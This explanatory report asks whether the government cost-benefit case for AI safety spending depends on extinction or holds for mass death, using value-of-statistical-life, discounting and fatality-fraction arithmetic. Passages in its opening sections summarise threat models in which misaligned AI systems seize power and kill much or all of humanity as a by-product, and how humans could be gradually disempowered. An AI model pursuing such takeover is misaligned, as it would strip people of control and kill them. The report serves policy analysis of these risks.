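# Does the policy case for reducing AI risk need extinction, or is mass death enough?

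## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field believe that future systems could kill everyone, and they want governments to spend money on reducing that risk. Governments already pay to prevent deaths in road and air travel. They decide how much to spend using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its benefits, both measured in money. The case for AI safety can be made the same way, by estimating how many people alive today a policy would save on average and valuing those lives much as a transport ministry would.

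That procedure does not depend on everyone dying. If an AI disaster killed half of humanity, about four billion people would die, so a policy that made the disaster less likely would still have a large benefit to weigh against its cost. Yet much of the writing on AI risk is about extinction, and some philosophers think the death of the last survivors would be worse than all the deaths before it, because no later generation could then exist. Whether the policy case needs that view, or the claim that everyone would die, depends on what the case has to establish.

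### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of every human being. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how it could happen without AI hating humans. AI systems seize effectively all power, then expand their industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take the living world apart for material, and people die as a by-product. Predicting extinction requires a stronger argument than predicting a disaster. People live across the planet in very different circumstances, so one has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

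Mass death is an event that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. An AI system could cause one by starting a pandemic in a failed bid for power. The minimum share is a matter of convention. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2025) sets its threshold at five billion deaths. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups scenarios in which "all or almost all humans are killed" into one category, which includes both extinction and the worst mass deaths.

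The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. Extinction always qualifies, but a war that killed nine people in ten would not if civilization recovered, even after many thousands of years. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a collapse, to which AI could contribute, that leaves some people alive but permanently unable to restore a viable civilization.

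Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, and it too may involve few deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how it could happen without a coup. Firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do. States come to depend on taxes on AI profits and lose their reason to represent citizens whose labor they no longer need. People might stay rich for a long time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues classify the outcome as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could become lethal because people who control no resources may be unable to get even food.

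### The formula

For deaths among people now alive, the benefit of a policy is:

**benefit = reduction in probability × fraction killed × population × value per life**

The reduction in probability is how much the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe, which may be much less than the chance itself. A program that lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade from 1.0% to 0.9% achieves a reduction of 0.1 percentage point, or 0.001. The fraction killed, *f*, is the share of the population that dies if the catastrophe happens, so *f* = 1 is extinction. The population is everyone whose life the government counts, which may be all of humanity or only its own citizens. The product of these three terms is the number of deaths the policy prevents in expectation, or on average across possible outcomes. The last term converts those deaths into money. Governments commonly use the value of a statistical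 life (VSL), which is the total amount people will pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided.

This report's own calculation, shown below, assumes a world population of 8 billion, a reduction in risk of 0.001, and a value of $1 million per life, a round figure chosen only to keep the sums easy.

| Fraction killed (*f*) | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Extinction compared with this outcome (1/*f*) |
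|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | $8 trillion | the same |
| 0.9 | 7.2 million | $7.2 trillion | 1.1 times as bad |
| 0.5 | 4 million | $4 trillion | 2 times as bad |
| 0.25 | 2 million | $2 trillion | 4 times as bad |
| 0.1 | 0.8 million | $0.8 trillion | 10 times as bad |

The last column is the benefit at *f* = 1 divided by the benefit at each other *f*, which simplifies to 1/*f*. Extinction is therefore twice as bad as the death of half of humanity. Going from 99% dead to 100% dead adds only about one percent to the loss, though Derek Parfit, the philosopher behind much of this debate, thought that step far larger than the step from no deaths to 99%. The formula leaves out his reason because it uses current-lives accounting, which counts only the deaths and life-years of people alive today. For the same reason, it gives almost no weight to disempowerment without deaths, where *f* is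 close to zero, however much living people would mind losing control.

Nobody knows *f* in advance, so the calculation should use an average over the possible outcomes. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems (systems that act against their developers' intentions) take over, the chance of extinction is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.51, so someone who had assumed that takeover kills everyone and now adopts his figures should cut the benefit of preventing takeover roughly in half. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His estimate depends heavily on his view that an AI in full control could keep humans alive for less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a faint motive to spare them might be enough. One commenter put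 the chance of AI systems caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would push *f* back up toward 1 and raise the benefit, though it would not quite double.

The ratio 1/*f* holds only if the reduction in probability stays the same, and often it will not, because disasters that leave survivors can be far more likely than disasters that do not. Asteroids illustrate this, since astronomers can estimate how often they strike. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of a book on catastrophe by the American judge Richard Posner, gives figures for two sizes. A ten-kilometer asteroid could kill all 6 billion people then alive and arrives about once in 100 million years. A two-kilometer asteroid might kill 1.5 billion, with a chance of about 1 in 250,000 each year. The larger strike would kill four times as many people but is 400 times as rare, so it accounts for 60 expected deaths a year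 against 6,000 for the smaller one (own calculation). "AI could kill a quarter of us" is likewise a weaker claim than "AI could kill everyone", and therefore easier to believe. Whether the gain in probability makes up for the lower *f* is an empirical question, and there are no past AI disasters of this kind from which to estimate the answer.

### Whether to act, how much to spend, what to buy

Greenblatt also remarks that whether takeover kills 25% or 90% of people in expectation should not change anyone's actions much. Under the formula, going from 25% to 90% multiplies the benefit by 3.6, which can be enough to change some decisions but not others.

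Suppose first that a government only wants to know whether a program's benefits exceed its costs. Replacing extinction with mass death multiplies the benefits by *f*. If *f* is one half, a program whose benefits were 20 times its cost now has benefits of 10 times its cost and still passes easily, while a program with a ratio of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and fails. In general, the result changes only when the original ratio is between 1 and 1/*f*. An advocate can therefore concede that some people would survive and still justify a program whose original ratio is above 1/*f*.

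The best amount to spend is more sensitive to the size of the loss, because each further dollar usually buys less safety than the one before. Parson uses a simple relation in which the probability of catastrophe equals *k* × *E*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *E* is spending, *k* is a constant, and *a* measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. If the government minimizes spending plus expected loss, the best level of spending is proportional to the loss raised to the power 1/(1 + *a*). Halving the loss then lowers the best budget by less than half, for example by 29% when *a* is 1 and by 37% when *a* is one half (own calculation). Real risks may not change so smoothly with spending. As Parson notes, the right budget for a terrible risk is zero if no measure can reduce it, and a modest sum may be enough if some cheap measure removes it. In either case, a change in *f* might make no difference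 to spending.

Whether the distinction between extinction and mass death affects the choice among measures depends on the measures being compared. Two research programs that make the same AI takeover less likely have the same *f*, so it drops out of the comparison, and the better buy is the one that lowers the probability more per dollar. But a shelter that kept ten thousand people alive through a catastrophe would hardly change the death toll, and yet it might prevent extinction. Someone who cares about later generations may therefore think the shelter is the best use of the money, even though someone who counts only current lives has little reason to build it.

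### Where the debate came from

Posner's book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), was among the first attempts at a cost-benefit analysis of extinction. Parson reports that Posner priced an asteroid strike that ended humanity at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives never lived, at $50,000 each. For a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, Posner used $2 million per life and arrived at $3 quadrillion. He thus valued the loss of a quarter of humanity at five times the loss of all of it. This happened because Posner applied his own rule that cut the value of a life about a hundredfold when the probability of death fell below one in a million. Parson found none of the reasons for that rule "remotely persuasive." At $2 million per life throughout, extinction would cost $12 quadrillion, four times as much as the smaller strike, which matches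 1/*f*. Posner's doubling for future lives would make it eight times as much (own calculation).

According to the magazine Reason, Posner also valued a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion in a talk on the book, which is more than his figure for human extinction. He counted $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, wrote that the expected value of preventing extinction could be high even at very low probabilities, because it "represents the value of all future human lives." He too worked through the example of asteroids. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) treats his paper as the first more formal numerical estimate in the field. Future lives supplied nearly all the value in Matheny's estimate, whereas they had only doubled the toll in Posner's,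 so anyone who gave no weight to people not yet born had no reason to accept Matheny's total.

That disagreement became public in 2022 among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them held longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions today, and they often used it to introduce AI risk. In February, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued in *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (Nanda, 2022) that this was unnecessary. He thought a 1% chance of AI causing extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify working on the problem under most reasonable moral views. He also noted that extinction was a very high bar, since it includes the deaths of Australian farmers and nuclear submarine crews, and that the case for a disaster killing almost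 everyone was much stronger. He wrote that the difference matters a lot to longtermists but that he did not care about it as much.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued similarly in an online forum post in April, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He wrote that people respond to the news that AI might kill them and everyone they know without needing a theory about the year 30,000. He also described a hypothetical case where the theory would matter, a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a person who counts only the living could be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that such choices come up in practice. His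 example also depends on the war killing everyone. If it killed half, the poverty program would win by two to one on current lives (own calculation). Slow Boring's newsletter post *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* took the same side. According to its subtitle, curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas."

The word extinction reached a far larger public a year later. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced that leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is odd, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill a great many people and still leave survivors. The sentence gives no reason for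 the priority, so people can endorse it out of concern for themselves, for others alive today or for people who do not yet exist.

Positions have since diverged. Shulman and Thornley hold that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter. An Australian minister said much the same in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), but argued that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as size, because nothing recovers afterward. Those who follow Parfit and Matheny rely on what Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, call the "long-run argument," that extinction deserves priority because it prevents every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden's answer to the question in their title is "not in standard population models." Others, including Lifland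 (2022) in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubt that saving current lives is enough to justify the priority, given the other good uses of the same money. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to Alexander, worried that people who care only about the present generation might judge AI's risk small compared with what it could do for them, and want it built faster.

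## How governments price a risk of death, and whether the price fits a risk to everyone

The last term in the formula is the value per life, which the table above set at $1 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage point would be worth about $114 trillion (own calculation), close to what the world produces in a year. The department uses its figure to judge things like guardrails and seat belts, so it is unclear whether the figure still means anything at that scale.

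### From $1,420 to $14.2 million

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay up to $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,420, or $14.2 million. If nobody removes the risk, one of them will die on average, because 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. The group is therefore willing to pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death, and that sum is the VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same answer:

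**VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million**

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $14.2 million, and most of them could not raise that much to save themselves.

Economists estimate the rate mainly from wages. If two jobs need the same skills, but one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,420 more, the workers who take it are accepting $1,420 for the added risk. Because real jobs differ in other ways too, researchers compare thousands of workers and adjust for education, experience and industry. In The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, the legal scholar Caroline Cecot writes that the American consensus on the VSL draws heavily on this work, which the economist W. Kip Viscusi helped to pioneer.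 The method has known weaknesses. Workers may misjudge the danger, those who choose risky jobs may mind risk less than other people do, and some of the extra pay may be for dirt or night shifts.

The main alternative is the stated-preference survey, which asks people what they would pay to reduce a described risk. Surveys can cover retired people, parents deciding for children, and dangers that no job involves. But the payments are hypothetical, and people often offer similar sums for very different reductions. Someone who would pay $100 to remove either a 1-in-100,000 risk or a 1-in-10,000 risk has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $1 million by the second. There is at least plenty of evidence. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points to a recent OECD review that compared 277 valuation studies from 49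 countries.

### Official values, and whose lives they cover

The American figure was $9.1 million in 2012. The US Department of Transportation raises it for inflation and real income growth, assuming that a population 1% richer will pay 1% more for safety. The economist Charles Jones uses $10 million in his model of spending on AI risk.

Britain's official value is far lower. A transport minister told Parliament that his department counted £1.14 million for each death prevented on the roads or railways, according to Hansard (2002). The London Economic later reported a figure of around £1.8 million across UK departments and an academic study that proposed £8.59 million. At recent exchange rates, £1.8 million is about a sixth of the American value, a much larger gap than the one between British and American incomes. Using the American value rather than the British one therefore multiplies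 the calculated benefit of an AI safety program by about six, while assuming that a catastrophe kills everyone rather than half of everyone doubles it.

The values are lower still for poorer countries. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, offer interim estimates for health projects around the world. They project that the global average will rise by 159.8%, from about 3.8 million international dollars (own calculation) to 9.77 million by 2100. Because the VSL depends on income, a death in a poor country can count for less, so they want analysts to show separately who gains and who pays.

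In practice an agency may not count that death at all, because agencies mostly count their own country's residents. The White House budget office sets the rules for American agencies in Circular A-4. The 2003 edition tells analysts to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The budget office rescinded that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. About 340 million people live in the United States, some 4% of humanity, so an agency following the rule would leave about 96% of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe out of its main estimate.

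Some analysts price years of life instead of lives. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* distinguishes the VSL from the value of a statistical life-year and from willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. If the average person has 40 years left and the discount rate is 3%, a VSL of $14.2 million equals about $614,000 per year of life. At that rate, preventing the death of someone with nine years left would be worth $4.8 million (own calculation). Extinction would kill people of every age, so the average victim would have about as many years left as the average living person. Switching to life-years would therefore change the value of preventing extinction little. Preventing a pandemic that mainly killed the old would be worth much less, while preventing one that mainly killed children would be worth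 somewhat more.

### Deaths that lie in the future

Governments also discount benefits that arrive later, at rates that vary a good deal, as the following figures show (own calculation from the official rates).

| Yearly discount rate | Where it applies | $1 of benefit in 10 years | $1 of benefit in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, higher rate | $0.51 | $0.13 |
| 3.5% | UK, standard rate | $0.71 | $0.36 |
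| 3% | US, lower rate | $0.74 | $0.41 |
| 2% | US, 2023 revision (rescinded) | $0.82 | $0.55 |
| 1.5% | UK, effects on health and life | $0.86 | $0.64 |

The US discount rates of 3% and 7% come from the 2003 circular. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes the move from those rates to 2% and back. Income growth partly offsets the effect of discounting. In its 2013 guidance, the US Department of Transportation told analysts to raise the VSL by 1.07% a year before discounting. With that adjustment, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about $8 million today at a 3% discount rate and $2.6 million at 7% (own calculation).

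HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) divides Britain's standard discount rate into three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.5%, and 2% reflects the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Health and life get the lower rate because a year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. The remaining 1% allows for "catastrophic risk," which covers unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters. This allowance makes sense for most projects, since a disaster might destroy a bridge before anyone has had much use from it. It is awkward for a program meant to prevent the disaster, because the appraiser discounts the program's benefits for the kind of event it is supposed to make less likely.

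An independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), has since proposed a way around this. It recommended a standard rate of 3%, but 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe disasters, because such projects bring the most benefit when people are poorest. A program to prevent an AI catastrophe looks similar to the review's examples, pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, though the review does not list one. For a catastrophe ten years away, lowering the rate from 7% to 1.5% raises the present value of preventing it by about 70%, slightly less than the difference between losing half of humanity and losing all of it.

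### What changed in Washington in 2026

On January 15, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on emissions from gas turbines, many of them in power plants. The EPA estimated that the rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate (EPA 2026). It put no dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone, although reducing these pollutants had supplied most of the benefits in many of its earlier analyses. The agency said its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision," especially where it had applied one national average value to each ton of pollution. It will keep estimating emissions in tons, but will not put a dollar value on their health effects until it has more confidence in the models.

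Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, replied that the EPA had reported ranges and confidence intervals for decades and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. Costs are uncertain too, but the agency discussed that uncertainty in six lines and still put the costs in dollars. Cecot writes in The Regulatory Review that leaving out a large benefit while counting the costs in dollars makes a rule look worse than it is. The EPA itself had estimated that a 2024 standard on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, Neal Fann and his coauthors estimated that the health benefits lost by repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants are more than double the savings the EPA claimed for the repeal.

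An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not pricing health effects doesn't mean ignoring them. The legal effect may also be smaller than the headlines suggested. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that presidents created the requirement to weigh costs against benefits by executive order, and that Congress told the EPA to set most clean air standards on other grounds.

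The EPA's objection would apply much more strongly to AI, a risk that has no past cases. An official who considers air pollution deaths too uncertain to price after decades of research is very unlikely to accept an estimate of deaths from AI. The critics' answer would also apply, since refusing to price the deaths would in effect value them at zero. The VSL is still in use elsewhere in the government, and the Department of Transportation reissued its values in March 2026.

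The second change concerned children. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had decided to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. Commissioner Richard Trumka, in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, predicted that the policy would "save countless kids from horrible deaths." The agency withdrew it on February 24, 2026. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) gives several reasons, including that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also cites the outcry in 2003, when the EPA had applied a discount to people over 65. A single value for all ages is again the norm. If all agencies had adopted the double value, the estimated benefit to Americans of preventing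 extinction would have risen by a little over a fifth, because roughly that share of US residents is under 18 (own calculation).

### When the risk is large

An average American worker's chance of dying from an injury on the job is around 1 in 30,000 a year, so wage studies cover risks some 300 times smaller than 1%. Extrapolating from these studies, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $142,000 to each person, while the United States produces only about $90,000 per person in a year. Across the whole population, removing that risk would be worth $48 trillion, or more than a year and a half of national output. Saving the whole population from certain death would be worth $4.8 quadrillion, more than twenty times everything American households own (own calculation).

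People cannot pay more than they have, so at some point the multiplication has to fail. A simple model gives an idea of where. Take someone with *w* = $3 million to spend over the rest of their life and no heirs. Suppose each extra dollar is worth less to them the richer they are, so that their wellbeing is ln(*w*/*m*), where *m* is a sum so small that living on it would be no better than death. For this person to have a VSL of $14.2 million, ln(*w*/*m*) must be 4.73. The most they would pay, *x*, to remove a risk of death *p* is the payment that leaves them no better or worse off than they were with the risk:

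**ln((*w* − *x*)/*m*) = (1 − *p*) × ln(*w*/*m*), so *x* = *w* × (1 − *e*<sup>−4.73*p*</sup>)**

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most this person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| 0.1% | $14,200 | $14,170 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $139,000 |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $1.13 million |
| 100% | $14.2 million | $2.97 million |

On these assumptions (own calculation), the official price is almost exactly right for a reduction of 0.1 percentage point, the size used in the examples so far. It is 2% too high for a reduction of one point, about a quarter too high for ten points, and nearly five times too high for certain death. A different *w* or curve would change these numbers, but the error would still grow with the size of the reduction.

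So $142,000 being more than a year's income is less of a problem than it looks, provided that people can spread the payment over a lifetime. They could not do so if the same 1% risk came back every year, because they would owe more than their income every year. The whole world could not borrow the money either, since nobody would be left to lend it. But $142,000 is the value of the benefit to each person, and people would have to pay only what the program costs. A program that removed the risk for $10 billion would cost each American about $30, and to justify it one needs only to show that the benefit is larger than that.

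The wealth limit also narrows the gap between extinction and mass death. The person in the model would pay $1.84 million to remove a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, their own risk would be 10% and they would pay $1.13 million to remove it. By this measure extinction is 1.6 times as bad, compared with twice as bad using 1/*f* (own calculation). For the much smaller risk reductions that a single safety program could plausibly achieve, the ratio stays very close to 2.

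A high background risk of death, by contrast, raises the amount people will pay for safety. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), by John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser, describes a "dead-anyway" effect, in which people who will probably die have less use for their money and so give up less by spending it on safety. In the model above, someone who already faces a 50% chance of death would pay about twice as much for a small reduction in risk as someone who faces almost none. By this reasoning, people who think an AI catastrophe is likely should use a higher VSL than the official one.

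For projects large enough to change how rich a society is, Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury not rely too heavily on a standard schedule of discount rates, and that analysts estimate the effects on wellbeing directly. The same advice seems right for the value of a statistical life (VSL) when the risk at stake is ten percentage points or more.

### When the deaths come together

An AI catastrophe would kill many more people than a car crash, and the deaths would happen together. Suppose each of 340 million Americans faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. If the risks are independent, about 34,000 people will die, which is not far from the annual toll on American roads. If the risk instead comes from a single event that would kill everyone, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 340 million will die, and otherwise nobody will. Each person's risk and the expected number of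 deaths are the same in both cases, so a standard analysis values removing either risk at $483 billion (own calculation).

There are reasons to think the single event would be worse. It would destroy the hospitals, farms and governments that any survivors depended on. People may also pay more for protection that covers everyone, because it covers their families. And parents give up less by spending money they had saved for their children, since that money would be useless if the children died at the same time. There are also reasons to think the single event would be less bad. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved, unlike separate deaths. And people might pay much less to be among the last few alive than to survive an ordinary year.

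Fairness is another reason not to put a premium on deaths that happen together, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a hazard is certain to kill one particular person and spare another. Exposing each of them to an independent 50% risk instead seems fairer. The expected toll is still one death, but anyone who prefers this arrangement accepts a 25% chance that both will die.

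Even so, regulators have sometimes given extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Under the Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare, although making it ten times as rare would keep expected deaths equal. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed research on whether the public shares this attitude. They compared how society views one accident that kills many people and many accidents that kill one person each, with total deaths the same. They found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it.

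Viscusi's *Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2009) reports a survey in which a nationally representative sample of Americans made a series of paired choices between preventing deaths from different causes, with traffic deaths as the benchmark. Respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing one on the roads, and almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. If people wanted to pay extra whenever many die at once, they should have valued preventing a natural disaster death more highly than preventing a traffic death. But the causes also differ in blame and familiarity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

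Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes came closer to isolating the effect of scale in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), a study for the London Underground. People would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the road, because of the setting rather than the number who might die together. Rheinberger tested scale directly in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010) by asking lay people and hazard experts to choose between risks of accidents with 1 to 100 possible deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to the larger accidents.

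An advocate of AI safety who multiplies the ordinary VSL by expected deaths is therefore not obviously leaving out a premium that the public would want to pay. But a hundred deaths is the scale of a bad train crash, and every community in these studies would have survived the accident. The findings may not apply to four billion deaths, let alone eight billion.

Mass death would also ruin the survivors' economy, a loss that the VSL does not include. Most earlier economic models of catastrophe counted lost consumption (the goods and services people use) but left out the deaths. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck count both in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021). They use the VSL to convert deaths into the fall in consumption that would do equal harm to wellbeing, then add the two losses and estimate what share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid them. They estimate that it would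 give up 10% or more each year to avoid major pandemics. Part of that comes from the risk of economic slumps, because each risk makes people willing to give up more to avoid the other.

The same two economists showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society should not necessarily prevent every disaster that would be worth preventing on its own. Each program leaves people a little poorer, so paying for the next one reduces their wellbeing more, though this effect is negligible for small programs. A government facing several large threats therefore cannot approve an AI program simply because its benefits would exceed its costs if it were the only program.

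Counting the survivors' losses narrows the gap in badness between mass death and extinction, because only mass death has survivors. If half of humanity dies and everyone else loses a fifth of their lifetime consumption, extinction is 1.9 times as bad as mass death for the person in the model above, instead of twice as bad. If the survivors lose nine-tenths of their consumption, it is only 1.35 times as bad (own calculation). For anyone who counts only people now alive, the formula's 1/*f* is therefore an upper limit on how much worse extinction is, unless the survivors would end up better off than they are today.

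## One government's calculation, step by step

Carl Shulman, who has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley put official American values into the formula. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* they consider whether the United States should spend $400 billion over ten years to make nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters less likely. They count only American lives and start from some of the least generous official values, but still conclude that the spending would be worthwhile, even for Americans who care only about themselves.

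### From a century of risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has ever happened, so they cannot estimate the risk from past cases and mostly use Toby Ord's estimates. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a constant risk of 1.85% per decade.

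World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so 5 billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of humanity. Shulman and Thornley assume that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else. On that assumption, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which they estimate is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The $400 billion would pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage point. The table shows the rest of the calculation, first with their cautious inputs and then with the ones they find more reasonable.

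| Step | Cautious inputs | Favorable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in probability | 0.1 point | 0.5 point |
| Fraction killed | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Expected American deaths prevented, out of 330 million people | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Benefit before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Yearly discount rate, over ten years | 7% | 3% |
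| Benefit today | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by the $400 billion cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

They discount the benefit heavily by assuming that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

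The favorable ratio is about twelve times the cautious one. A factor of 5 comes from the authors' judgment that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 points, and a factor of about 2.5 comes from the higher VSL and the lower discount rate. With those two official values but without the judgment about effectiveness, the ratio is 4. The VSL has risen to $14.2 million since the paper was written, which raises the cautious ratio from 1.6 to 3.3, even at a 7% discount rate (own calculation).

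### How many people would have to die

Five-ninths is already well short of extinction. To see how much further the death toll could fall, we can change only the fraction killed, *f* (own calculation).

| Fraction killed (*f*) | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit ÷ cost, cautious | Benefit ÷ cost, favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,174 billion | 2.9 | 36 |
| 5/9 | $652 billion | 1.6 | 20 |
| 0.34 | $400 billion | 1.0 | 12 |
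| 0.1 | $117 billion | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.03 | $35 billion | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | $12 billion | 0.03 | 0.4 |

(The benefit at five-ninths is $652 billion here and not $646 billion because Shulman and Thornley round down along the way.)

With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if the catastrophe kills about 34% of people, or 2.7 billion out of 8 billion. Counting only Americans already alive raises the figure to about 43%. With the favorable inputs, the break-even point is about 3%, or a little over 200 million people worldwide. So an official using the cautious inputs could justify the package only if the catastrophe would kill an enormous number of people, but it wouldn't have to cause extinction. An official using the favorable inputs could approve the package even if 19 in 20 people would survive.

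The *f* in this calculation is the fraction of Americans killed, since the government is counting only them. This equals the fraction of people killed worldwide in an extinction, but the two could differ widely in a mass death. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill a larger share of Americans than of Brazilians, while a famine after a war elsewhere might kill a smaller share of Americans than of people in countries that import their food. Shulman and Thornley's assumption of equal risk could be wrong in either direction, and it matters more the further the scenario is from extinction.

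The size of the country matters even more. Britain has about 69 million people and officially values a life at £1.8 million, or roughly $2.4 million. Using those numbers instead of the American ones, the same package is worth about $47 billion to Britain, an eighth of its cost, and would be worth only $84 billion if the catastrophe killed everyone (own calculation). Britain therefore could not justify buying the package alone, whatever fraction of people died, but it could justify paying a share. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about the United States. On their cautious inputs, a $1 trillion program that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for America alone but worthwhile for a coalition that split the bill.

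### AI on its own

Almost none of the $400 billion is for AI. The itemized costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up. About $300 billion of that is for pandemics, up to $10 billion is for nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. AI therefore accounts for about 3% of the cost, though Ord estimates that it makes up more than half of the risk. The ratio for the whole package mainly reflects the value of pandemic spending.

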